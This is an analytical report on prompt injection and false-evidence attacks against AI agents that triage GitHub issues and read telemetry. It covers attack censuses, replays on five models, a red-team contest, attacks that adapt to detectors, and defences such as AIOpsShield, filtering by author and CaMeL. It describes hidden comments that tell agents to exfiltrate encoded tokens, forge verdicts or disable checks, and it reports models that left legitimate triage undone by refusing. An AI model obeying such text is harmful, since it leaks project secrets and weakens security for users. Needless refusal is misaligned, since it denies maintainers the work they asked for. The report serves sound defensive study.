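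A report's claim and its proposed fix can each be wrong even when no attacker is involved. In November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that uses AI to search important free software for security holes, sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities with reproducers and, in many cases, proposed fixes. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs. The remaining report described correct code as vulnerable, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

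An agent that trusted the sender and applied every fix would therefore have added a security hole to curl. Some of the other proposed fixes were almost exactly right, but more often the maintainers had to work out the fix. The scanner sent another 25 findings in the first week of December. According to *Daniel's week* of 5 December 2026, the maintainers have put off all of them until after the next release.

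## How often such attacks occur and how often they succeed

Most of the people who sent invented bug reports to curl were not trying to mislead an agent, so those reports don't show how often strangers do try. Answering that question requires distinguishing three quantities. Exposure is the number of systems an attacker could reach. Attempts are the attacks people actually make. Success is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wants.

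Tenet's count of 2,388 organisations with usable Sentry keys measures exposure, and its 85% success rate comes from its own tests. Neither figure shows how often strangers forge Sentry errors. Wang and colleagues found 496 exploitable workflows in 440 repositories. The true number is somewhat higher, because 13 of 400 alerts that only other scanners had raised turned out to be real. This count also measures exposure, since a workflow can be exploitable for years without anyone attacking it. In 79% of the 496 workflows, a stranger's text could lead to a change on GitHub, such as a label or a comment, and in 62% it could lead to a shell command or another tool call.

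### Counting hidden text on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo, of the security company Radware, made the first large count of attempts on GitHub. Their count covered the 95 million issues and pull requests from June to September 2026, plus about 47.6 million older items and comments from GH Archive, the public record where Bargury found the deleted Cline issue.

The researchers first searched one month of GitHub text for 3,721 suspicious phrases. This left 123 candidates, of which 116 were false alarms, such as ordinary English, vulnerability reports that quoted an attack, and tests of injection detectors. So they looked for hidden text instead, whatever its wording. In issues, pull requests and comments, they looked for HTML comments.

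| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| All issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| Contain hidden text, apart from routine notes by known bots and apps | 4,902,477 |
| A fast model suspects an injection | 34,448 |
| A stronger model agrees | 13,141 |
| The text does not come from the project's own template | 5,251 |
| Human reviewers confirm that the text addresses an AI | 2,281 |

The template check matters because GitHub copies a project's template into every new issue or pull request. A hidden note that a maintainer wrote once can then appear under hundreds of contributors' names.

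The reviewers read all 5,251 remaining items. They confirmed 32 of the 1,019 items that the stronger model had labelled as attacks, and found another 11 among items that it had put in a milder category. Relying on the models alone would have overstated the number of attacks more than twentyfold.

Two thirds of the 2,281 texts were orchestration markers. Another 374 steered what an agent writes, including 43 requests for an AI reviewer to write in Japanese, and 345 were defensive, such as notes telling contributors' agents to leave part of a form to a human. Nakibly and Babo define an attack as hidden text that tries to make someone else's agent act against that party's interests. Only 43 texts were attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items.

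### The 43 attacks

In 19 of the 43 attacks, the attacker wanted the agent's secrets. The most elaborate of these used an issue on Google's Gemini CLI project, disguised as a bug report about unusual characters in a key. A hidden comment addressed the project's duplicate-finding agent by its role and referred to a made-up maintenance mode. It told the agent to encode its GitHub token and store it under a name that resembled the agent's normal output, so that a later step might publish it. The encoding would also have prevented GitHub from automatically masking the token in logs.

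Another 16 attacks tried to get the agent to do an unrelated task. Eleven were copies of one issue, which a single account filed in 11 of its own repositories on the same day. Before working on the issue, an agent was supposed to star the account's repositories and follow the account. The last eight attacks tried to forge an agent's verdict, for example by getting a triage agent to report that an issue had passed its checks.

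More than half of the 43 attacks (24) targeted a particular agent that the project ran: 17 a triage agent, five a CI agent and two a review agent. Nineteen attacks were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine attacks (21%) named the agent's real tools or output fields. Those names appear only in the project's workflow files, so the attackers had read those files first.

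Some of these attackers were probably researchers or bounty hunters. Six of the attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack worked, and the median attacker's account was 2.8 years old. Nakibly and Babo still count these attacks, because the same services can receive real secrets.

The average rate is a poor measure of the risk to any one project. At one attack in 3.3 million items, a web shop that receives three issues a day would get its first attack after about 3,000 years, but Gemini CLI received four attacks between March and August 2026.

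When Nakibly and Babo checked again on 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 texts were still online and intact, one had been edited, and eight were gone. Seven of those eight were copies of the star-and-follow issue, whose author had removed the repositories. Microsoft's Wassette was the only attacked project that had removed the text. Maintainers had closed some of the other issues, but an agent can still read the text of a closed issue.

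### Attacks the census would miss

The census covers only hidden text, so it leaves out the best-documented attack of the period, in which the instruction to Cline's triage agent was visible in an issue's title. Nobody has made a comparable count of visible instructions. They could be far more common than hidden ones, because many agents read a report before any person does.

False evidence would not show up either. A forged bug report that describes a security check as a fault contains nothing addressed to an AI, so a reviewer would take it for an ordinary bug report. The search of issues would also have missed the link with no visible text that IBM's testers used, because it covered only HTML comments.

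The census took comments only from GH Archive, which by August 2026 held only about 2% of new issues. The census did not cover code, commit messages, agents' configuration files, private trackers, error feeds or server logs. The 43 attacks are therefore a minimum for GitHub, and the census does not estimate how many occurred through other channels.

Nakibly and Babo also searched the README files, which visitors' agents read, of the two million most popular repositories. Four contained attacks, but there were only two different texts, each found in two copies of the same repository. One was an instruction for any language model to buy a cryptocurrency token. They found no attacks in the README files of 250,000 newly created repositories.

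### Hidden instructions on the open web

Text aimed at machines is similarly common on the open web and on GitHub, and most of what is on the web is not an attempt to steal anything. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 known injection phrases and their variants. After the matches were checked, 12,075 injections on 285 sites remained. That is about ten per million addresses, compared with 16 per million items in the GitHub census, including harmless ones.

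Site operators had written four fifths of these injections themselves. Many wanted to keep AI scrapers away from their content, identify them, or make them produce rubbish. Searches of two databases of internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387. Of these, 157 were meant to plant a command and only 13 to extract data. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of the texts. A search for known phrases will miss new wording and most other languages, so these figures are minimums too.

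Google reported similar findings in April 2026. It mostly found pranks, attempts to promote a business, and text meant to deter AI agents. The few attempts at data theft were crude and did not use the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not give the counts, which may be small.

### Replaying the attacks on five models

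The census records what people posted but not whether any agent obeyed. To estimate that, Nakibly and Babo gave each of the 43 attacks to five models from 2026. Each model played the kind of agent that the attack targeted and had four tools: a shell, a file reader, and tools for adding labels and posting comments. The researchers recorded the tool calls each model requested in a single response, without carrying them out. They then repeated every run with the HTML comments removed, and counted an action as obedience only if the model did not also request it in the second run.

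| Model | Obeyed the attack | Gave no answer | Gave no answer with comments removed | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 16 | 4 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 22 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 43 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 of 43 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, obeyed eight attacks (19%), one of them only in part. In one run it contacted the attacker's server and printed some of the runner's settings. In four others it applied the labels the attacker wanted. Seven of the eight attacks targeted triage agents, which is worrying because a project that runs an agent on every new issue has good reason to pick a small, cheap model.

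Claude Opus returned no answer in 22 runs and Claude Sonnet in 16, which stopped the attack but also left the legitimate job undone. A stranger might be able to keep an agent from handling somebody else's bug report by adding a hidden comment to it, but the replay did not test this. Some refusals remained after the hidden comments were removed, so the visible text probably triggered those.

No model carried out an attack once the comments were removed. This was expected, since the models no longer received the instruction, but it confirms that the hidden text caused the eight successes.

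These results are approximate because each model gave only one response. The prompts were also simpler than those of the real projects, whose own safeguards could make the attacks harder or easier.

### How much zero out of 43 proves

A model that obeys none of 43 attacks may still obey some attacks of the same kind. Suppose that each attack has the same chance *p* of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that all 43 fail is then (1 − *p*)^43. The usual convention is to keep every value of *p* for which a result this good would still occur at least 5% of the time, so the upper bound is the *p* that satisfies

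(1 − *p*)^43 = 0.05

This gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/43), or about 6.7%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of 7%. So the replay is compatible with a model that obeys one such attack in 15.

The 11 copies of the star-and-follow issue are practically one attack, so they should be counted once. That leaves 33 attacks and raises the upper bound on the success rate to 8.7%. Pooling the four resistant models into 172 failures would lower the bound to 1.7%, but that would be misleading because every model received the same texts, and a text that fails against one model is likely to fail against the others.

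The bound also applies only to attacks like these 43. It says nothing about an attacker who writes a better one.

### A competition for attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public contest to attack AI agents, run by Gray Swan AI, which sells security testing for AI systems. Several co-authors work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were among the targets. The 464 contestants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, such as an agent reviewing a pull request. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply.

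Of all attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded least often against coding agents (2.5%) and most often against agents that used other tools through text (4.8%). Even against Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Newer models have since replaced most of the models tested.

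Contestants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom know as much, so Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the rates are too low in another respect, because they average over every draft, including those by beginners, while an attacker can reuse a text that has already worked.

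The organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model, and the success rate ranged from 2.5% for Opus 4.5 to 53% for Qwen3 VL. The 44 texts in that set that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. An attacker who does not know which model a project uses would therefore do better to develop the text against the most resistant one.

### From one attempt to many

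If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% (Opus 4.5 in the competition) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 2.5% (coding agents in the competition) | 22% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 6.7% (the bound from the replay) | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

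The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that a failed attempt doesn't change the next one's chance of success. This is rarely true. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another Gray Swan test, in which a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. The likely reason is that some tasks are much harder to attack than others. If attacks always failed on 40% of tasks, the overall success rate could not exceed 60%, however many attempts were made.

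An attack's success can depend more on the setting than on the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. Safeguards reduced the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%. Comparable figures for other companies are scarce. When VentureBeat compared the safety documents for the leading models of spring 2026, only Anthropic's showed how success grows with repeated attempts.

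An attacker may also learn from each failed attempt, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed. The assistant that IBM's researchers tested explained in its comments why an attack had not worked.

An attacker who sends one issue to each of 1,000 projects is less likely to attract attention than one who sends 1,000 issues to a single project. If each issue has a 0.5% chance of success, five will succeed on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if most of the projects run the same model, the outcomes will tend to be correlated, so the same text may fail everywhere or succeed at far more than five projects.

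### Why demonstrations succeed more often

The replay's success rates of zero to 19% are far lower than Tenet's 85% or the roughly 90% for telemetry attacks. Four differences probably explain most of the gap, though no experiment has varied them one at a time.

Researchers choose a target that they know will read the text and has the tools to act on it. A stranger who posts an issue often doesn't know whether an agent will read it or what tools that agent has. This helps explain why few real attempts do harm, but it can't explain the low rates in the replay, where every model received the text and had a shell.

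The text of the attack matters more there. Isbarov and colleagues tested eleven scenarios designed for particular kinds of workflow, but only nine of the 43 real attacks named the target agent's actual tools or output fields. Several of the real attacks open with an official-sounding override, like the standard phrases that failed completely in the telemetry study. False diagnoses worked far better in that study, but nobody has tested them on any of the five models in the replay.

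All eight successful attacks in the replay were against one of the five models. The telemetry figure comes from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are much older than any of those five.

Researchers also usually revise an attack until it works, and they seldom write blog posts about attacks that never do. In the replay, each text was tried once on each model. Some of the 43 attackers may also have tested their texts privately, but the census can't show how many.

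### The case that the danger is overstated

Nearly all the evidence that suggests a large danger comes from measurements of exposure or from demonstrations. Researchers searched 142.7 million items for real attempts and found 43. A quarter came from one account whose owner wanted stars for their repositories, and some of the rest were probably research. None of the 43 has led to a documented theft. On the web, more than half of injections are meant to make an AI produce rubbish, and hardly any are meant to steal data.

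The models are also improving quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic tested. In Gray Swan's more general test, which allowed 15 attempts, the success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. By the calculation above, zero out of 129 still allows a true rate of up to 2.3%, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Still, other companies' older models did far worse. Script injection is also an easier option for attackers, and many repositories still allow it.

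This argument is convincing for an ordinary project that gets a few issues a day and uses a current large model. It is weaker as a forecast, because a low attack rate in 2026 may only show that attackers had little to gain while few projects ran agents.

### The case that the danger is understated

The 43 attacks came from a search for hidden comments, which left out visible instructions, nearly all comments, every private tracker and error feed, and all false evidence. Successful attacks may also go unnoticed. Thousands of the winning attacks in the competition left no sign in the agent's final reply, so the absence of reported victims is weak evidence that there are none.

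Averages also don't show how attackers choose their targets. Nearly half of the attacks went to six companies whose software many other people use, and one success there can be enough to affect those users. Cline's maintainers could not have judged their risk from a rate of one in 3.3 million. Attempts cost almost nothing, and most of the texts stay online for months, so a weaker model or an agent with more permissions may read them later.

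Better models help less than the first case assumes. Many projects will use small models for routine triage, and a model that recognises a planted instruction may still act on false evidence, as Gemini 3.6 Flash sometimes did in the study by Kanaan and colleagues.

This second case is stronger for a project that publishes widely used software. Such a project is a likely target, its agents read the channels where nobody has measured attacks, and one successful attack would affect everyone who installs its releases. Its maintainers would do better to consider what their agent could do if misled than to rely on how few attempts have been detected.

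## Filtering reports before the agent reads them

A project that accepts reports from strangers can still filter what its agent receives. Suppose a visitor sends the web shop the false error report that gives the payment signature check as the cause. The shop could run a detector that estimates whether the message is an attack and blocks it if so. It could also mark the message by putting it inside tags and telling the agent that the tags contain a visitor's data, not instructions. Or it could rewrite the message, replacing the visitor's words with a neutral label such as "Message#7", so the agent learns that an error occurred but not what the visitor wrote.

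### Why detectors miss false evidence

The simplest detector is a list of suspicious phrases. When Nakibly and Babo searched GitHub this way, 116 of the 123 matches they reviewed were false alarms. Twenty-nine of the false alarms were vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted an attack, so a phrase filter would block some reports meant to warn maintainers.

More advanced detectors use a trained model. In the extended version of their telemetry paper, Pasquini and colleagues tested Microsoft's PromptShields, Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 and a research system called DataSentinel. Each examined the agent's incoming data line by line. PromptShields and Prompt-Guard 2 missed every planted text, and DataSentinel caught 15%. None raised a false alarm on clean text, but this means little for the two detectors that flagged nothing.

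Pasquini and colleagues give two reasons for these failures. A standard injection is meant to replace the agent's task, whereas a false diagnosis changes only the information the agent uses to do it. Developers also train such detectors mostly on ordinary prose, and log records look different. Training on logs might fix the second problem but would help less with the first, because a true diagnosis and a false one can have the same wording. Telling them apart would require checking whether the web server really lacks support for the site's encryption, which can't be determined from the text.

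DataSentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025). If the model fails to repeat the key, DataSentinel flags the text as having diverted the model. A forged log line that blames an outdated web server can pass this test because it gives the model no reason to stop repeating the key.

The line-by-line test may have put the detectors at a disadvantage. A detector that compared many records might notice that repair advice is out of place in a user-name field, as GPT-4.1 sometimes did.

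### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Developers often test a defence on a fixed set of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that such tests are misleading because a real attacker can keep changing the text until it works. They attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. In the original tests, attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

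One of their methods is an automated search in which a language model proposes variations on an attack, software scores the results, and the best variations start the next round. When the target was a detector, the search also used the detector's confidence score. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while people in a public contest collectively succeeded in all of them.

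Some of the successful attack texts resemble false evidence. One that got past Protect AI's detector claimed that a new company policy required staff to log each rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain temporary file. It did not mention ignoring earlier instructions. A detector strict enough to catch such texts would also block many genuine notes.

Attacks succeed more often when the attacker knows the defence. The defence MELON runs the agent a second time, asking it only to summarise the same material. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON flags the material as containing an injection. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without knowing how it worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge, by adding a sentence that told any system writing a summary to disregard the planted instructions. False evidence would probably pass without this addition, because a model that is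 only summarising a log isn't trying to repair a fault and has no reason to repeat the tool calls.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power and feedback on each attempt. A stranger filing an issue usually has less of both, but can get some feedback by testing an attack beforehand. For example, anyone can download Prompt-Guard 2 and try texts against it, and Khan tested the Cline attack on a copy of the repository. The experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may resist more of these attacks even without a filter.

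Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, which would include the official-sounding overrides in the GitHub census.

### Marking text as data

Pandey and Bhujang tested a simple form of marking on security logs. They put each field in tags labeled with its name and told the model to treat the contents as untrusted data. Two better-known methods are Spotlighting, which uses special delimiters to separate trusted text from outside text, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text.

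Nasr and colleagues found that known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two methods, but their search raised the rate above 95% for both. One text defeated Prompt Sandwiching by presenting the attacker's task as a check that the agent had to complete before fulfilling the user's request, a claim that repeating the request did not discredit.

Marking would not stop false evidence even if the model followed every tag, because a false diagnosis in a log is data, and the agent's job is to draw conclusions from data.

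Marking also depends on the model recognising where each piece of data ends. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this. An agent receives a GitHub comment as a record with separate fields for the author and the text. The researchers wrote a comment whose text imitated the end of its own record and the start of another, in which a maintainer seemed to recommend a command. The user had told the agent to apply only a maintainer's fix. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all treated the forged record as real. They asked the user to approve the command, but gave the maintainer's supposed recommendation as the reason.

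In one common format, the tool that fetched the comments escaped the attacker's quotation marks. An ordinary parser would have seen a single comment, but the language models often treated the escaped marks as real boundaries. Across six models, forged boundaries in JSON, a widely used format for structured data, worked in 31% to 43% of attempts. When Choi and colleagues tested leading agent defences, planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, but false data of this kind succeeded up to 50% of the time.

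Even if Sentry's MCP server escaped the Markdown in every error message, it might therefore not reliably expose a forged heading. Boundaries that an attacker cannot predict should work better. In a related attack on web-browsing agents, Choi and colleagues had to guess the identifier of a button on the page. They succeeded against three agents that numbered the buttons in order, but failed against ChatGPT Atlas, which used random identifiers. Unpredictable boundaries protect only the structure of the data, so a false statement inside them can still mislead the agent.

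### How AIOpsShield rewrites telemetry

AIOpsShield, the defence that Pasquini and colleagues designed for telemetry, does not try to judge whether a text is hostile. It removes outsiders' words from every record it recognises. The defender prepares it before putting the agent to work:

1. The crawler and fuzzer from the attack tool go through the application again, but send a harmless test string instead of an attack. The defender can add entry points that the crawler missed.
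2. AIOpsShield collects all the logs, metrics and traces and picks out the records that contain the test string, including versions with changed capital letters or a common encoding.
3. It turns each of these records into a template that separates the fixed wording from the parts that vary. For loosely structured log lines, a language model writes the template as a regular expression, a pattern that software can match against text. The model also names each varying part, for example "username". Any part that contained the test string counts as untrusted.
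4. Software checks that the template matches, and returns it to the model with an error message if it does not. To keep the pattern from depending on the test string's particular characters, the model works from five copies of the record with different random strings in that place.

Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield intercepts the telemetry the agent requests. When a record matches a template, it replaces the untrusted parts with labels. In the shortened example below, an attacker has tried to log in with a false diagnosis as the user name and has put similar text in the field for the referring page.

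| Version | Log line |
|---|---|
| Before | `error: User login failure: User: [false cause and remedy] is not registered, referrer: "[similar text]"` |
| After | `error: User login failure: User: User#12 is not registered, referrer: "Referrer_url#16"` |

A repeated value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one strange user name accounts for a hundred failures. The original text stays in the log, where people can read it.

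The preparation produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel-booking site and 132 for the online shop. Pasquini and colleagues then repeated their attacks, which had succeeded in about 90% of trials, and none worked. To test whether AIOpsShield impaired ordinary work, they gave an agent 12 diagnosis and repair tasks, three times each, with no attacker present. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it.

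Both results are probably too favourable. The same fuzzer found the entry points for the templates and carried out the attacks, so the test was unlikely to reveal entry points that the fuzzer had missed. The 12 tasks involved only two kinds of fault, a missing database user and a wrong network port, and text written by a visitor would not help to diagnose either. The agent failed five of the tasks every time without AIOpsShield, so only the other seven could show whether AIOpsShield made the agent perform worse.

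### Where the premises of AIOpsShield fail

One of AIOpsShield's three premises about telemetry is that the defender can list every kind of record that might contain an outsider's text before the agent starts work. Pasquini and colleagues argue that the defender has the advantage here, because an attacker knows at most as much about the source code as the defender does. But an attacker needs only one entry point that the defender missed. Some text also takes a long time to reach a log. In the web shop, a customer's delivery address might sit in the database for weeks until a nightly job fails on it and logs it.

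The templates can also go out of date. If the shop's developers reword an error message, it may no longer match its template. AIOpsShield alters only records that match a template, so the new message would reach the agent with the stranger's words intact. The developers could repeat the preparation before each release. They could also withhold every unrecognised record, but the agent would then miss new error messages, which are often the most important ones after a release.

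Filtering also assumes that telemetry has enough structure for software to separate the outsider's words from the rest. Pasquini and colleagues accept that some applications may produce records that no pattern can capture, and they recommend checking the automatic templates by hand because they may contain mistakes. One of their published templates accepts any character in a user name except a line break. If the logging software did not encode line breaks, a name containing one might escape the template, much as it would have forged an entry in an older log.

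The remaining premise, that outsiders' words contribute little to finding a fault, is false when the input itself causes the fault. If the web shop's checkout fails for everyone with an apostrophe in their name, the agent sees only that User#12, User#31 and User#40 had trouble, not the apostrophes. The premise is also false when the agent is investigating an attack. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* treats hiding a planted string as a failure because the string is evidence. It proposes checking separately whether the string appears in the agent's report and whether the agent acts on it. Even in the telemetry experiments, the planted text was the clearest sign of an attack.

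Placeholders can't replace the text of tickets and bug reports, because a triage agent that received only "Title#1" and "Body#1" would have nothing to work with. Pasquini and colleagues limit their claim to telemetry and call outside text irreplaceable in general uses of language models. Choi and colleagues conclude that sanitising outside data can stop their attack but greatly reduces usefulness. A project could get part of the benefit of filtering by asking reporters to choose the software version and affected feature from fixed lists, and letting the agent sort issues by those answers alone.

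Even when all three premises hold, the attacker's text can still reach an agent later. In the extended version of the paper, AIOpsShield restores the original values in the agent's final report. If a second agent then carries out the repair, it reads the planted text, so Pasquini and colleagues advise leaving the labels in place in that case. AIOpsShield also does not remove the errors themselves, so an attacker can still cause hundreds of real failures and choose when the agent starts, but can no longer supply an explanation through the records AIOpsShield covers.

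### Removing hidden text

A filter cannot remove all of an issue's text, but it can remove the text that people do not see. When Nakibly and Babo removed HTML comments from the attacks they replayed, none succeeded. GitHub applies the same filter to user input before it reaches its Copilot cloud agent. The filter makes a maintainer's approval more meaningful, since the maintainer and the agent then read nearly the same text. It does not stop attacks in visible text, such as the issue title in the Cline attack or a false bug report.

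Removing every hidden comment would also delete ones that projects rely on, such as orchestration markers and settings for AI reviewers, which are far more common than attacks. The OpenHands projects use a hidden notice to tell agents not to edit the part of a pull request where a person vouches for the testing. A pull request to pandas-stubs, a companion to the data-analysis library pandas, contained a hidden plan for an agent to split the work into five smaller pull requests. Projects could move such notes into visible text or configuration files, but first they would have to find out which ones they depend on.

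Invisible characters can hide instructions, but ordinary writing uses them too. Persian uses one to control how letters join, and some emoji and flags also need them. Nakibly and Babo decoded all 1,797 passages of invisible characters in the README files of two million repositories. Almost all were legitimate, and only one was an instruction to agents, which asked them to praise a particular contributor's work. A filter that removes every HTML comment could also damage bug reports, because a report about a broken web page may need to quote a comment in a block of code, where GitHub displays it.

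### Filtering by author

Nakibly and Babo recommend removing outsiders' hidden text but keeping hidden text from the project's members and bots. This is a sensible compromise, because honest outsiders seldom need to hide anything from the maintainers. The rule would have removed the hidden text from 29 of the 43 attacks, because those came from accounts with no association with the target project.

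Another 13 came from the repository owner's account, including the 11 copies of the star-and-follow issue. Those copies targeted the agents of people who came to work on the project. Those agents would have to treat the owner as an outsider, so the same text may need different treatment depending on whose agent reads it.

Templates complicate the rule further, because they put the maintainers' own hidden notes into issues that strangers file. A filter could compare hidden text with the stored template and keep what matches. It would need a stricter comparison than the census, which also accepted texts that shared 85% of their words. That threshold is reasonable for counting, but in a filter it would let a stranger add a short instruction to a long copied note.

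Ordinary software has to check the author before the model sees the text. If the agent does the checking, a stranger can invent a maintainer inside a comment, as Choi and colleagues did. A workflow can instead check the role that GitHub attaches to each comment. The Kings_Herald request would still have passed this check because it came from the project's own bot.

A project could extend the rule to visible text and show its agent only what members write. This would keep out strangers' planted instructions and most of their false evidence, but it would also keep out most of the reports a triage agent is meant to sort. The rule makes more sense for a coding agent. A maintainer could read a stranger's bug report, describe the fault in their own words and give the agent only that description. The agent would never see the stranger's wording, but a maintainer who believed a false report would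 repeat its claim with a member's authority.

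## Limiting what an agent can do after reading

Filters and training make it less likely that a stranger will deceive an agent, but some forged reports will still get through. An operator can prepare for this by limiting the harm a deceived agent can do. These limits don't depend on recognising the attack, so they can work against false evidence as well as planted instructions.

Limiting an agent enough to make it harmless may also leave it with little use. The access that lets the web shop's agent repair a broken checkout at night also lets it break a working one. This trade-off matters less for agents that only investigate. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research, lists several agents that companies use on their own systems. One of them, KRCA, cut diagnosis time by 77.3% over six months. Another, XiHe, helped with more than 3,000 incidents and cut the time to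 find the cause by 25.8%. The companies that built the agents reported these figures, and nobody has replicated them. If they are roughly right, an operator could remove an agent's ability to change things and keep a good part of its value.

### Minimal permissions and withheld secrets

The simplest limit is to give an agent only the access its job requires. OpenAI (2026) points out in *Agent security in the enterprise* that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions are authorised there. With the shop's deployment token, the agent can release any version of the shop, including one without the signature check, although the developers only wanted it to release small fixes.

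A service can enforce an agent's permissions regardless of why the agent made a request, so minimal permissions work equally well against planted instructions and false evidence when the harmful action lies outside the agent's job. They can't prevent harm within the job, because an agent that has to change settings can change the wrong one. Permissions can also be broader than the job requires. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent in a GitHub workflow may inherit the workflow's token permissions and other credentials.

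Jobs that strangers can start should hold no secrets, but an agent needs a key to call its model. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how GitHub Agentic Workflows solves this problem. The agent runs behind a firewall in a container, an isolated environment on the runner. Its requests to the model go through a separate proxy that holds the key, and its MCP requests go through a gateway that holds the tokens for those tools. The agent can use these services without seeing the credentials, so no instruction can make it print them.

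GitHub says that restricting a coding agent's file access trades usefulness for security, because the agent needs compilers, scripts and other files from the runner. Its engineers let the agent read the runner's files but hide selected directories. A secret in a directory they forgot to hide would presumably still be exposed.

Withholding secrets from an agent prevents their theft, but attackers usually forge evidence for other purposes. The stranger who wants the signature check turned off needs the agent to use its access. Taking away the deployment token still helps, because the agent can't release the change without it.

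### One model that reads and another that acts

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models, an arrangement described in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026). A privileged model sees only trusted instructions and chooses the actions, while a quarantined model reads the outside text but has no privileged tools. Suppose the shop's developers ask for an e-mail summarising the day's issues. The privileged model has software fetch the issues, the quarantined model summarise them and the mail tool send the summary, without reading the summary itself. An instruction hidden in an issue could corrupt the summary, but it could not directly add another action.

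CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, develops this idea by fixing the plan before any untrusted text arrives. The privileged model writes the whole task as a short program, which an ordinary software interpreter runs. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the interpreter also records where each value came from and who may read it. A policy uses these records to allow or deny each tool call. For example, it could stop the agent from e-mailing private data to someone not allowed to read it.

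CaMeL guarantees that outside text can't add actions to the plan, but false information can still affect which of the planned actions run. A plan for repairing the shop would need branches, such as "if the signature check is rejecting valid payments, turn it off". If the quarantined model uses the error feed to decide whether that condition is true, a stranger's forged errors can lead it to answer yes, and the interpreter then turns off the check as the plan specifies.

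Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They demonstrated it on agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agent's plan included a routine for closing cookie notices, and a fake notice inside an advertisement sent the agent to an attacker's website. They ran these tests without policies, which are hard to write for actions as vague as a mouse click. A policy could stop the shop's agent from turning off a check because of text from strangers, but the agent would then ignore genuine error reports too.

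Planning in advance also works poorly when the untrusted data specifies which actions are needed, as Foerster and colleagues note. A bug report, for example, may list the steps to reproduce a fault. An agent investigating an incident has a similar problem, because it chooses where to look next based on what it finds in each log. On a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, Foerster and colleagues' design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss tends to shrink as models become more capable.

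The protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues applied CaMeL separately to a coordinator, an agent that read a database and an agent that sent messages. They asked the coordinator to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The coordinator's privileged model never read the data, but its program pasted the summary into a request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as its user's words, so it obeyed an instruction planted in the database and e-mailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

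The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The same fault could arise wherever one agent diagnoses an incident and writes repair instructions for another.

### Requests that ordinary code checks

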